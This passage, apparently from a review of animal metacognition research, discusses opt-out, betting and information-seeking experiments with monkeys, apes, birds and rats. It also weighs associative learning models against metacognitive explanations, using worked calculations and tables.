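It bets high on 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so its bets are quite informative about which answers are right. It earns 150 tokens, while always betting low would earn it 100.

A second monkey is equally accurate but bets high much more often, on 57 of its 60 right answers and 38 of its 40 wrong ones. It bets high 95% of the time in both cases, so its bets don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It earns only 62 tokens. Someone who looked only at the right answers might think it judged its own memory better than the first monkey did.

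A common measure of type-2 sensitivity compares the rate of high bets after right answers (H) with the rate after wrong ones (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(75%) is about 0.67. This makes d′ 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35, for the first monkey and 0 for the second.

Now suppose a third monkey bets high on 56 of its 60 right answers (93%) and 22 of its 40 wrong ones (55%). The difference is 38 percentage points, smaller than the first monkey's 50, but its d′ is about 1.38, almost the same as the first monkey's. By this measure, the third monkey can tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well but is more willing to bet high. It earns 124 tokens, fewer than the first monkey, because it bets high on too many wrong answers.

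The formula assumes that confidence after right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width, which may not be true. The type-2 result also depends on the type-1 task. If half of the questions are trivial and half impossible, even a crude sense of one's own memory will separate right answers from wrong ones well. A comparison between species therefore has to match the difficulty of the type-1 task as well as allow for boldness.

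The same caveat applies to declining. In the earlier example with 60 remembered samples, the monkey that declined 36 tests got 88% of the rest right. A more cautious monkey with no better access to its memory could be more accurate by also declining tests on samples it half remembered.

### Pigeons, crows and rats

Birds have mostly done better with bets than with decisions made before the test. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, review two studies, one of pigeons and bantams (small chickens) and one of large-billed crows. In both, birds showed signs of monitoring uncertainty when they judged an answer they had already given, but not when they had to judge their memory before the test. Only some of the pigeons and bantams showed these signs.

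One explanation is that the birds based their bets on how long they had hesitated, a cue they didn't have before the test began. Another is that they did monitor their memory but needed to see the test first, just as familiarity helped the monkeys. Both explanations fit the difference between the two kinds of judgment.

The evidence that pigeons can pass these tests has become somewhat stronger since Hampton concluded in 2009 that they did not pass reliably. Beran mentions a 2011 study by Adams and Santi in which pigeons had to remember how long a stimulus had lasted. Like the rhesus monkeys, they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they were forced to take. Other pigeons have learned to request extra information. However, earlier experiments, including Inman and Shettleworth's in 1999, gave inconsistent results, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due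 to the birds and how much to the tasks.

The choice of material may matter with rats. Hampton's method relies on pictures, which suit monkeys better than rats because rats find their way largely by smell. In 2017 Victoria Templer, Keith Lee and Aidan Preston used odours instead. A rat smelled a sample and later had to find the matching odour, and the researchers reported that the rats' metacognitive responses transferred between different versions of the test. Beran cites Templer's argument that researchers get stronger evidence when they take a species' natural tendencies into account. The odour test also avoids the problem of the middle-length noise, since a rat cannot sort a forgotten odour into a category between short and long.

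Crystal, who changed his mind about his own rats, remained sceptical about the whole literature. He wants researchers to check whether models without metacognition can explain each new result before they claim to have found metacognition.

### Jays and the shuffled cups

Loconsole and colleagues tested Eurasian jays, members of the crow family that hide food and later have to find it. Nine birds took part, but two lost interest, leaving seven for the analysis. The experimenter put a bird's favourite food under one of two red cups while the bird watched, then shuffled the cups. Easy trials had one move and difficult trials had three or four. The bird could lift either one red cup or a blue cup that always hid its second-favourite food.

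As a group, the jays made more errors on difficult trials and chose the blue cup more often. Individual birds varied a great deal:

| Jay | Blue cup, easy trials | Blue cup, difficult trials | Correct when it chose a red cup, difficult trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
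| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Loconsole and colleagues count Dolci, Jaylo and Poe as successes because they chose the blue cup on significantly more than half of the difficult trials. This standard is odd because a bird that monitors its uncertainty should opt out more often when the task is harder, but need not do so more than half of the time. Chinook went from 7% on easy trials to 43% on difficult ones, a rise about as large as Jaylo's. Only Godot's rate barely changed between easy and difficult trials.

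The evidence that the three successful birds could tell when they knew the answer is weaker than it looks. Loconsole and colleagues argue that a bird reacting only to the number or duration of the shuffles would have been at chance on the difficult trials it took. The three birds were right on about 80% of those trials. But the argument works only if they would have been near chance on the trials they declined, and the experiment had no forced trials to test this.

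If Dolci could follow the cups on 83% of all difficult trials but disliked long shuffles, she would have chosen the blue cup after most of them and got 83% of the rest right, which is what she did. The experimenter could have tested for this by removing the blue cup on some difficult trials. If Dolci's accuracy had then fallen to, say, 60%, it would have suggested that she had been choosing the blue cup mainly on trials she couldn't follow. The sample is also small, since Dolci's 83% amounts to about ten correct choices out of twelve.

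The jays also chose among all three cups at once, which makes this a concurrent test, although Loconsole and colleagues present their result as filling the gap left by birds that failed prospective tests. A jay that had lost track of the food might have had no strong tendency to choose either red cup and lifted the blue one by default. Hampton's design excludes this kind of response competition.

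The differences between the birds are also hard to interpret because the birds may have differed in boldness, self-control, or how much they wanted the better food. Loconsole and colleagues suggest these explanations and doubt that some jays lack the ability altogether, because an ability that gives an evolutionary advantage should not be exclusive to a few individuals. Poe chose waxworms over cheese only about 67% of the time, so he gave up little by choosing the blue cup. Godot may have been unable to tell when he had lost track of the food, or he may have preferred to gamble on a waxworm. A test with several different sure rewards would help separate these possibilities, since a bold bird should start to opt out once the sure reward is good enough.

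## Whether animals seek information when they lack it

Experimenters have to teach animals to opt out or bet, but animals already go and look in the wild when they are unsure. Call and Carpenter (2001) built a test around this behavior in *Do apes and children know what they have seen*.

### The tube task

The experimenter sets out two or three hollow tubes with their ends facing the subject and puts food in one of them. On *visible* trials the subject watches, and on *hidden* trials a screen blocks its view. The subject can then bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses one by touching it, and it gets whatever is inside. The experimenter records whether the subject looks before choosing.

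Three chimpanzees and three orangutans took the test with two tubes. Eleven chimpanzees, including the first three, took it with three tubes. Twelve children aged about two and a half also took the three-tube test, looking for stickers. All the groups looked more often on hidden trials. On hidden trials with two tubes, the apes found the food 83% of the time when they looked and 45% of the time when they didn't, about what they would get by guessing. The children found the sticker on 97% of hidden trials when they looked and 30% when they didn't.

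The test requires very little training. Five of the six apes in the first experiment looked on their first hidden trial, before the experiment could have taught them that looking helped. The experimenter also decides what the animal knows, rather than relying on a difficult stimulus. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* adds that the tubes all look the same and are equally likely to contain food, so no particular stimulus signals that a trial is hard.

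However, the screen is a public cue. The ape might have a simple habit of searching whenever it hasn't seen where the food is, and stopping when it finds some. This explanation, called *generalized search*, doesn't require the ape to monitor anything about itself.

Response competition can also occur in the tube task, because a strong urge to grab a tube can keep the ape from looking. Call and Carpenter found some evidence of this. When the apes had to wait five seconds before they could reach the tubes, they looked more often, and their success on hidden trials rose from 67% to 81%.

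Some apes chose correctly without ever seeing the food. In the first experiment, when an ape looked into an empty tube first, it chose the other tube without checking it on 27% of those trials. This counts against the idea that apes strictly follow a rule of searching until they see the food. It is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because with only two tubes, an ape that merely avoids the empty one would make the same choice.

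### Effort, delay and better food

Apes also look into the tubes on about a third of trials in which they have just watched the food go in. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, compares this to his own habit of checking for his passport on the morning of a flight. He knows where he packed it, but checking is easy and being wrong would have serious consequences. If apes look for the same reason, they should look less when it takes more effort, and more when the food is better or the memory is older.

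Call tested these predictions in gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, though not every species took part in every experiment. He made looking harder by angling the tubes so that an ape had to lean sideways and strain to see inside. Looking fell by 41% on visible trials and by 12% on hidden ones. The median chimpanzee's rate of looking fell from 58% to 25% on visible trials and from 100% to 92% on hidden ones.

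In another experiment, the apes saw where the food went and then waited between 5 and 120 seconds. On half of the trials, blocks covered the ends of the tubes so that the apes couldn't look inside and Call could measure what they remembered. After longer delays, the apes remembered less, and they looked more when the tubes were open. The delay is a public cue here, as it was for Hampton's monkeys, so this result alone doesn't show that the apes noticed their memories fading.

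Call also compared grapes with a food the apes liked less, orange or carrot. The apes looked more often when the food was a grape, even if they had seen where it went. In a separate test where they couldn't look, the median ape chose correctly every time with both foods, so the extra looking wasn't due to forgetting grapes more easily.

A simple calculation shows why all three factors should matter. Suppose the food is worth V, looking costs effort worth k, and an animal that doesn't look has probability p of choosing the right tube. If looking guarantees success, it is worthwhile when:

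(1 − p)V > k

On a hidden trial with two tubes, an animal has a 50% chance of choosing correctly without looking, so looking gains it half the food on average. If that chance is 95% on a visible trial, looking gains it only a twentieth. As looking takes more effort, the animal should therefore stop looking on visible trials first, while better food or a weaker memory should make it more likely to look. The same calculation applies to an AI system deciding whether to look up an answer.

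Call argues that behaviour this flexible is hard to explain without metacognition. But p in this formula could be just the strength of the animal's memory that the food is in the left tube, which is a first-order state. If an animal's looking depended on that strength, the effort of looking and the food at stake, it would behave as Call's apes did, whether or not it represented its memory as unreliable.

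One of Call's conditions is better at ruling out a habit triggered by the screen. After hiding the food behind the screen, he shook each tube, and the food rattled in one of them. Earlier work had shown that seven of the sixteen apes could find food by its rattle. These seven looked less often after the shaking than on ordinary hidden trials, and the other nine did not. All of the apes had seen the same screen and heard the same rattle, so the difference depended on whether they could learn anything from the sound. The evidence is modest because looking did not differ significantly between the two kinds of trial across all sixteen apes.

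### Ten macaques on Awajishima

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tried similar changes with free-ranging monkeys on the Japanese island of Awajishima, where people have fed them since 1967. About 30 monkeys began training and ten finished the experiment. In early trials with two tubes the monkeys seldom looked, so the researchers used four. This fits the formula, because a guess among four tubes succeeds a quarter of the time, so looking gains a monkey three-quarters of the food on average instead of half.

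There was no screen. On *obvious* trials, the experimenter put her fingers into only the tube that received the food. On *ambiguous* trials, she passed the food between her hands and then put her fingers into all four tubes. She raised or lowered the apparatus to change how much effort it took to look. The food was either a peanut, which the monkeys preferred, or a piece of carrot or sweet potato.

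The monkeys looked on 82% of ambiguous trials and 44% of obvious ones. On ambiguous trials, they found the food 82% of the time when they looked and 25% when they didn't, the rate expected from guessing. Nine of the ten looked significantly more after ambiguous baiting in at least one condition. However, the experimenter's hands moved differently on the two kinds of trial, and ambiguous baiting took longer, so the monkeys still had public cues to the type of trial.

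Changing the effort and the food gave these average rates of looking:

| Effort and food | Obvious trials | Ambiguous trials |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, carrot or sweet potato | 56% | 92% |
| High effort, carrot or sweet potato | 29% | 73% |
| Low effort, peanut | 54% | 92% |
| High effort, peanut | 37% | 69% |

We can learn little from the overall effect of effort, because the researchers chose the heights for each monkey so that it looked on 50% to 75% of trials at the low-effort height and 25% to 50% at the high-effort height. A more useful question is whether extra effort mainly reduced unnecessary looks. With the less preferred food, looking fell by 27 percentage points on obvious trials, when the monkeys didn't need to look, and by 19 on ambiguous ones, which is not a large difference.

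Individual monkeys varied widely. Izuna, Kikuhime and Tim looked significantly less on obvious trials when looking took more effort, but not on ambiguous ones. Gattsu and Puriko did the reverse. Puriko's rate of looking on ambiguous trials fell from 88% to 35%, although she needed to look on these trials. Subias and colleagues later wrote in a review that macaques and great apes reduce only unnecessary looking when the effort rises. The group results don't support this, because the monkeys also looked significantly less on ambiguous trials, as did the apes on hidden trials in Call's experiment.

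Better food had no significant effect on the group. Each monkey provided four comparisons between the two foods. Three of the 40 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The monkey looked less for a peanut in two of the three and more in the other.

Only one monkey, who from the individual results must be Tim, responded to both effort and food as Call's apes had. On obvious trials with the less preferred food, he looked 63% of the time when looking was easy and 26% (7 of 27 trials) when it was harder. When the food was a peanut, he looked on 52% of the harder trials (12 of 23), but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). One animal out of ten is poor evidence that macaques weigh information as flexibly as apes seem to.

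### Why look at food whose place is known?

On obvious trials, the macaques looked first at the tube with the food 95% of the time, so they clearly remembered where it was. When they chose without looking, they were right 99% of the time. Looking could therefore raise their chance of getting the peanut by only about one percentage point, yet they looked on 44% of these trials. Either looking took very little effort, the monkeys underestimated their own memory, or they had another reason to look.

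The rival explanations make different predictions about such looks:

| Explanation | When the animal remembers where the food is | If the food is better |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized search | It doesn't look | No change |
| Response competition | It seldom looks, because it wants to grab the food | It looks less |
| Checking for a mistake | It looks in the remembered tube | It looks more |
| Anxiety about losing the food | It looks in the remembered tube | It looks more |
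| Pleasure in seeing food | It looks in the remembered tube | It looks more |
| Curiosity about where the food is | It doesn't look unless some doubt remains | No change unless some doubt remains |

Generalized search explains this result poorly. An animal that searched only because it had forgotten would not look first at the right tube so reliably.

Changing the food is a good test of response competition, because a grape should make an ape more eager to grab the tube and so less likely to look. Call's apes instead looked more for the grape. Subias and colleagues say that response competition is also contradicted by their own study, in which four macaques tended to look more for peanuts, but none of the increases on obvious trials was significant. The case against response competition therefore depends mostly on the apes. Even they looked more when they had to wait before reaching, so response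 competition may explain some of their behaviour.

Apes might also look because they enjoy seeing food, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Call replies that apes who enjoyed the sight of a grape would look equally often on visible and hidden trials, but they looked more on hidden ones. However, an ape might look on hidden trials to find the grape and on visible trials because it likes seeing it. The delay experiment is a better reply, because there is no obvious reason an ape would enjoy seeing a grape more after two minutes than after five seconds.

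An anxious ape might well look more after a long delay or when the food is better. Call thinks anxiety doesn't explain why the apes looked less when looking took more effort, since they should have been just as anxious. This doesn't seem to me to rule out anxiety, because an animal motivated by hunger may also give up on food that is too hard to reach. Call also suggests that an anxious ape would still have to assess what it knows. But a weak memory might cause anxiety directly, without the ape representing the memory as weak.

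The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams attribute this looking to curiosity. On their account, which Subias and colleagues discuss, an animal that didn't see where the food was hidden enters a state whose content is a question, "where is the food?", and this drives it to search. The question is about the food rather than the animal's own knowledge, so the animal responds to its ignorance without representing it.

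Comparing hidden and visible trials can't separate curiosity from metacognition, because either would make the animal look when it lacks information. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, treats it as a discovery that apes monitor their uncertainty and gather information to make better decisions. The tube task is much better evidence that apes gather information than that they monitor their uncertainty.

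Curiosity is a weaker explanation for looking when the animal already knows where the food is. Subias and colleagues suggest that some monkeys may look in these cases because they find it hard to stop themselves. They propose measuring self-control separately and checking whether the monkeys with the least self-control look most often on trials where the food's location is obvious. This would help separate impulsive looking from deliberate checking, but it wouldn't show whether an animal that checks represents its own memory as fallible.

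### When the search is not for hidden food

Other designs make generalized search less likely by having the animal find out something other than an item's location. In one experiment that the Subias review describes, chimpanzees trained to use language knew that an item was in an opaque box and had to name it. If they didn't know what the item was, they checked the box first.

In another study, Cathal O'Madagain and his colleagues showed chimpanzees two rewards through lenses that changed their apparent size. After a chimpanzee had chosen the one that looked bigger, the experimenters turned the boxes so that the other looked bigger. The chimpanzees then often peeked in from above before making their final choice. They had already seen both rewards, so a rule of searching until food appears can't explain the peeking. Curiosity can still explain it if the chimpanzees were wondering which reward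 was bigger.

A further control tests whether animals look even when looking can't tell them anything new. Capuchins looked into opaque bent tubes that could never show them the food, and also into transparent tubes whose contents they could already see. This looks more like a search habit than an attempt to fill a gap in knowledge. But in another study, three out of five capuchins looked significantly less when they had watched the food go in, so what they have seen does affect how much some capuchins look.

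Failure to look can also be misleading. Dogs rarely looked through a window to check the boxes before choosing, and the one Arctic fox tested so far looked no more often when it hadn't seen where the food was hidden. Yet when dogs could look through a gap in a fence, they did so more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. The fox paper cites that result as a reason to let animals search in ways that come naturally to them.

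The rhesus monkeys that bet on their answers in Kornell, Son and Terrace's study also learned to ask for hints. They had to touch pictures in a particular order, which without hints they could learn only by trial and error. A hint showed them the next picture but meant a less appealing treat, and they asked for fewer hints as they learned the order. Asking for hints was useful and didn't involve searching for hidden food. However, the monkeys could have learned to ask whenever the pictures were new. In a stronger test, researchers would compare equally familiar pictures and check whether a monkey requested hints at just those points in the sequence where it would otherwise have gone wrong.

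Foote and Crystal gave rats a comparable choice, letting them hear a noise again before judging its length. On some trials the rat had to answer at once, on others it had to hear the noise again, and on the rest it could choose. A rat that asks for a repeat when it is unsure will mostly do so after noises it found hard to judge, while forced repeats occur regardless of how hard it found the noise. On difficult noises, it should therefore be more accurate after forced repeats than after those it chose. The rats showed this pattern, which the researchers' model without metacognition did not predict, but the overall results were mixed.

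## Associative learning models that reproduce the results

Associative accounts explain an animal's choices by its history of rewards and by generalisation from one stimulus to similar ones. In the versions discussed so far, the animal learns to decline particular stimuli, such as noises of intermediate length. Since 2008, a different kind of associative model has been harder to rebut, because the animal in it never learns when to decline.

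### A worked example

Suppose an animal sees boxes of dots, numbered 1 to 5 from the sparsest to the densest. It has learned to answer Sparse to box 1 and Dense to box 5. Each answer has a *response strength*, which measures how strongly the animal tends to give it. The strength is 1 at the box where that answer was trained and halves with each step away, so for box x it is (½)^(x−1) for Sparse and (½)^(5−x) for Dense.

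The animal can also opt out. This has always brought the same small reward, whatever the box, so its strength is the same everywhere, say 0.3. On each trial, the animal makes whichever response is strongest:

| Box | Sparse | Dense | Opt-out | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.30 | Answers Sparse |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.30 | Answers Sparse |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Opts out |
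| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Answers Dense |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Answers Dense |

The animal opts out only for box 3, the hardest, because the other two responses are both weaker than opting out there. It does this without monitoring doubt or having learned that box 3 is special. If the strength of opting out were 0.2, the animal would never opt out, and if it were 0.6, the animal would opt out for boxes 2, 3 and 4.

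Animals don't perceive stimuli perfectly, so their behaviour changes more gradually than this. Suppose an animal perceives each box's density correctly on 50% of trials, misjudges it by one step on 20% in each direction (too sparse or too dense), and misjudges it by two steps on 5% in each direction. The animal now opts out on 50% of trials with box 3, 20% with boxes 2 and 4, and 5% with boxes 1 and 5.

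The example also produces the gap between chosen and forced trials. When the animal can opt out, it is right on 94% of the trials it takes with box 2. When it can't, it has to guess whenever box 2 looks like box 3, and its accuracy falls to 85%. With box 1, its accuracy is 100% when it can opt out and 97.5% when it can't. The gap therefore widens as the task gets harder, as Inman and Shettleworth had expected of a metacognitive animal.

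Crystal and Foote call this account, in which the animal has a constant tendency to opt out, stimulus-independent. They distinguish it from one in which the animal learns to decline in response to certain stimuli. Many controls test only the second account. If the experimenter changed the boxes, an animal that had learned to avoid certain boxes would have to learn again, but a constant tendency to opt out would carry over to the new ones.

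### What the published models assumed

In *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008), Smith, Beran and colleagues built the model that the example simplifies. They assumed that response strength falls exponentially with distance from the trained stimuli, that the opt-out has a constant strength because it is directly rewarded, and that the animal always makes the strongest response. Like Foote and Crystal's three rats, their simulated animals declined hard trials most and were more accurate on trials they chose to take than on forced ones. Smith was partly criticizing his own work, since he had started this line of research with the dolphin Natua.

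In *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) proposed a model with even fewer assumptions. In their "behavioral economic model", an animal perceives a stimulus imprecisely and chooses the response with the highest average reward for what it perceived. Near the boundary between short and long noises, either answer is often wrong, so both earn a low reward on average and a sure reward can be better. The researchers fitted the model to the results from Foote and Crystal's rats.

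However, with six pellets for a correct answer and three for declining, a rat that valued every pellet equally would never gain by declining, as calculated earlier. To explain why three of the rats declined so often, a payoff model needs an extra assumption about the rat. One plausible assumption is that six pellets are worth less than twice as much to a rat as three. If they are worth 1.6 times as much, the rat should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 62.5%.

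Macaques were the target of Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*. His simulations used reinforcement learning, in which the animal keeps a running value for each pairing of a stimulus with a response and adjusts it after feedback. In its standard form, the rule is:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current value, r is the outcome, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the animal learns. Suppose food counts as +1, a timeout as −2, and opting out as 0. The value of an answer that is always right rises towards 1, while the value of an answer that is right half the time settles around −0.5. The animal will come to prefer opting out over giving the second answer, but not over giving the first. It needs a record of past outcomes, but no representation of its own uncertainty.

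Crystal and Foote extended the response-strength model to memory. They suggested that seeing a picture leaves a memory trace that fades, and that the monkey's tendency to answer fades with it, while the tendency to decline stays constant. If the trace halved every 50 seconds and declining had a strength of 0.2, the monkey would start to decline after about 116 seconds. The same idea can explain why Hampton's monkeys declined when he left out the sample. Their only trace was of the picture from the previous trial, and that trace had been fading for a long time.

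This extension is still compatible with a metacognitive interpretation. Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take a test before they saw the test pictures, so the model works only if the strength of the trace controls that decision. Hampton would call this a private mechanism, because no observer can see how strong the trace is. Crystal and Foote reply that a monkey also uses the trace when it picks the matching picture, and nobody calls that metacognition. They and Hampton could agree about everything that happens in the monkey and still disagree about whether it amounts to monitoring.

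### Hampton's list of alternatives

Hampton sorts the rival explanations by what the animal responds to. *Environmental cues* are features of the stimulus or the test, such as a tone's pitch or the length of a delay. If an animal performs as well with new stimuli from the start, the old stimuli weren't controlling its choices. *Behavioural cues* are things the animal itself does, such as wavering or answering slowly. The remaining alternative is *response competition*.

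Applied to the experiments described earlier, his assessment comes out as follows:

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natua's tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys' memory for lists | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Tube tasks with apes and monkeys | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Foote and Crystal's rats | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
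| Kornell and colleagues' bets | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Hampton's two monkeys | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Introspection could explain every row of the table, but Hampton thinks researchers can only infer it by ruling out the other explanations. His own experiment comes closest to doing so, but he notes that a monkey might still recognise from its posture or arousal whether it had been attentive, and decline the test when it hadn't. This would explain the trials without a sample only if seeing a sample is what makes the monkey attentive.

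Results from individual animals can reveal a cue that an average would hide. In the experiment on memory for lists, both monkeys opted out most when the test picture had not been on the list. Abel did badly on these tests, so opting out made sense. Baker was very accurate on them and had little reason to opt out. Hampton suggests that Baker may have been slow to decide that a picture was new and opted out for that reason. Researchers could use the response times to test this explanation.

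The response-strength model is a form of response competition, but Crystal and Foote apply it even when the test is not on the screen. They therefore treat Hampton's experiment as unresolved, although it does best in Hampton's own table.

### Taking away the reward for declining

If the opt-out response gets its strength from reward, animals should not use an opt-out that earns nothing. Beran, Smith and others tested this in 2006 with two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys saw between one and nine dots and judged whether there were more or fewer than a central number, which the researchers changed between sessions. The monkeys could opt out by moving a joystick down to a question mark, which ended the trial and started the next one without giving them food, a hint or an easier question. Smith and colleagues report that the monkeys opted out most for numbers near the central number, whatever it was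 in that session.

Crystal and Foote identified two rewards that the design left in place. The monkeys had earned food in earlier experiments by moving a joystick down, and opting out let them avoid the 20-second timeout that followed an error. Crystal and Foote simulated the experiment with a constant opt-out strength and varied that strength from 0 to 1. Food per minute peaked at an intermediate strength, so a monkey could find a useful strength just from how quickly food arrived.

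Smith and colleagues object that opting out brings food sooner only if the monkey does it on hard trials. A simple case supports them. Suppose half of the trials are easy and the monkey always gets them right, while it has a 50% chance of getting the others right. Each trial takes three seconds, a correct answer earns one pellet, and an error adds a 20-second delay.

| What the monkey does | Pellets per minute |
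|---|---|
| Answers every trial | 5.6 |
| Opts out on a random half of trials | 4.1 |
| Opts out on every hard trial | 10.0 |
| Opts out on every trial | 0 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that a monkey must already have some way of monitoring difficulty before it can benefit from opting out. But in the response-strength model, the opt-out response has a constant strength, so it wins only when both answers are weaker. The monkey would only need to adjust that strength, without working out which trials are hard. One could reply that the weakness of both answers is how the monkey registers difficulty, but then the two sides are again describing the same process.

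### Delaying and reordering the feedback

Smith and others also tried to break the link between each answer and its outcome. In another experiment from 2006, two monkeys classified boxes as sparse or dense in blocks of four trials. They got no feedback until the end of a block, when they received all their food rewards and then all their timeouts, so they couldn't tell directly which answer had led to which outcome.

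One of the two monkeys still opted out selectively, and he continued to do so when the researchers moved him to new ranges of density. In these ranges he had never had immediate feedback on the difficult boxes, though he did get some on the easiest ones as he started each range.

The boxes came in 26 levels of density, and levels 1 to 13 were sparse. This monkey put the boundary too low, switching from Sparse to Dense at around level 9. As a result, he was right on 95% of the trials he took at level 6 but only 24% at level 13. He opted out equally often at both levels. His opting out depended on how far a box was from his own boundary, and level 6 was three levels away while level 13 was four.

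This is strong evidence against the idea that the monkey was avoiding boxes that had brought him timeouts. If he had been, he would have opted out much more at level 13. Crystal and Foote can still explain the result with a constant opt-out strength, which would exceed the strengths of both answers near level 9, where both were weak. But rewards were supposed to shape the strengths of the answers too, so it is strange that the tendency to answer Dense stayed so strong at level 13, where it was usually wrong. The delay may have kept him from learning the true boundary, but in that case his reward history explains little of what he did.

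Delayed feedback still carries some information about the reward for each response. Suppose a learner credits every response in a block of four trials with the block's average outcome, counting a correct answer as +1, an error as −1 and an opt-out as 0. The other three trials vary at random, so over many blocks they add the same amount to the average credit for every response. The response's own outcome contributes a quarter of its value. Answers that are right 95% of the time therefore end up with about 0.23 more credit than an opt-out, and answers that are right 24% of the time with 0.13 less.

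Given enough trials, a learner could therefore use scrambled feedback to learn to decline selectively, and Le Pelley argued that simple reinforcement learning is enough to explain such results. But this learner would also learn to treat levels 6 and 13 very differently, which the monkey did not do.

Justin Couchman and others (2010) combined delayed feedback with a change of task. After learning to judge density, monkeys had to tell shorter lines from longer ones, or rounder ellipses from flatter ones. In some of these tasks, they couldn't use the number of lit pixels to find the answer. The monkeys still opted out most on the difficult trials, as people did under the same conditions. Associations with particular densities can't explain this, but a general tendency to move the joystick to the question mark could, as long as the monkeys had learned the new answers well enough that the strength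 of each answer weakened near the new boundary. Like the transfer of bets in Kornell and colleagues' experiment, the result is stronger evidence against a rule tied to particular stimuli than against learned rules in general.

### Keeping the monkey's mind busy

In 2013 Smith and others gave macaques a second task to do while they classified boxes as sparse or dense, or opted out. The extra load on working memory disrupted opting out far more than it disrupted the Sparse and Dense answers. If opting out were a habit like those two answers, the load should have affected all three in much the same way. Similarly, people report far fewer tip-of-the-tongue experiences when they have to remember something else at the same time.

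Smith's group argues that associative models cannot explain the difference, because these models treat the opt-out as one more reaction to a stimulus. The difference is the best evidence so far that opting out involves a different process. One could add an assumption to the response-strength model that the load weakens the opt-out without affecting the answers, but nothing in the model predicts this.

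However, the memory load might also disrupt opting out more than the other responses because opting out is a weaker habit. The monkeys got food for correct answers and nothing for opting out, and a load may first disrupt whichever response is less practised or less rewarded. Researchers could test this by adding another response, such as a "middle" answer, that the monkeys use about as often and as reluctantly as the opt-out. If the load did not disrupt that response, a weaker habit would no longer be a good explanation. Even then, the result would show only that opting out needs working memory, not that the monkey represents its own doubt.

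### Seven hypotheses in one experiment

Benjamin Basile, Robert Hampton and their colleagues took a more systematic approach in 2015. They used a computerised memory task in which rhesus monkeys could take a test at once or see the answer again first, and compared memory monitoring with six rivals. Response competition, generalised search and behavioural cues have come up already. The others were:

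- *Rote response learning*: the monkey has learned a fixed response to the conditions of the trial and repeats it.
- *Expectancy violation*: the monkey reacts because something it expected is missing, as Hampton's monkeys might have done when he left out the sample.
- *Postural mediation*: the monkey keeps its body turned towards the answer, so that its posture does the remembering.

Hampton's review mentions a well-known case of the last kind. In early memory experiments, an animal in a start box saw a light come on above one of several doors and had to go to that door after a delay. Some animals solved the problem by facing the correct door until the experimenter released them. Such an animal could learn to ask for help whenever it wasn't facing any particular door.

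Basile and colleagues found no support for any of the six alternatives and repeated support for memory monitoring. This matters because an associative account that explains one experiment often fails on the next. An animal could pass Natua's task by wavering, the tube task by searching and a memory task by holding a posture, but it would need a separate strategy for each, whereas monitoring explains all three results.

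Elimination can rule out only explanations someone has thought of, though. It also can't separate monitoring from the response-strength account of memory, because the monkey's choice depends on how strong its memory is in both accounts.

### What a good fit proves

By 2016, Smith's group thought that associative models had too much influence. Some editors and reviewers were rejecting metacognitive interpretations whenever such a model fitted the data, and one distinguished colleague said that seeing such a fit had been a conversion experience. The group set out to show that a fit proves little.

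Researchers fitted two models to about 3,000 trials from one macaque, which had classified boxes at 60 levels of density or opted out. The first was a response-strength model with two adjustable numbers, one for how quickly the answers weakened and one for the strength of opting out. On average, its predictions missed the monkey's response rates by 1.9 percentage points. In the second model, the monkey monitors its uncertainty, sets two limits on the density scale, and opts out between them. This model also had two adjustable numbers, and its predictions missed by an average of 1.4 points.

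The monitoring model's better fit is weak evidence for it, because the two models make nearly the same predictions. When the group fitted the monitoring model to the associative model's predictions instead of the monkey's choices, the two differed by only 0.13 points.

The worked example shows why. With an opt-out strength of u, opting out beats Sparse when (½)^(x−1) is less than u, and beats Dense when (½)^(5−x) is less than u. The animal therefore opts out whenever the density it perceives lies in this range:

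1 + log₂(1/u) < x < 5 − log₂(1/u)

For u = 0.3, the range runs from about 2.74 to 3.26. An animal that monitored its doubt and decided to opt out within this range would make exactly the same choices. Raising u has the same effect as moving the limits apart.

Smith's group therefore accuses the associative modellers of a logical error. If an animal learns by association, the model will fit, but a good fit doesn't show that the animal learns by association, because another process could produce the same behaviour. The group objects to models that merely redescribe a curve. A model provides better evidence if it makes a prediction that could fail. For example, one theory of how animals form categories predicted that macaques would accept the most typical new item about ten points less often than they did, and this error counted heavily against the theory.

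In 2009, Crystal and Foote defended the associative account by appealing to Morgan's canon, a rule in comparative psychology that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. On their view, if the simpler model produces the data, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to add the secondary representation that metacognition requires. They would therefore prefer the associative model even when a metacognitive model fits equally well.

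Smith's group doubts that the associative explanation is simpler. It argues that defenders of that explanation have appealed at different times to unpleasant stimuli, reward rates, response times and wavering, whereas a single capacity to monitor uncertainty would cover perception, memory and foraging. People and monkeys also produce nearly identical curves, and people say that they opt out because they feel unsure. The group thinks it unparsimonious to explain the same curve by metacognition in one species and by conditioning in the other. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because people could feel unsure and say so even if a simpler process drove their choices.

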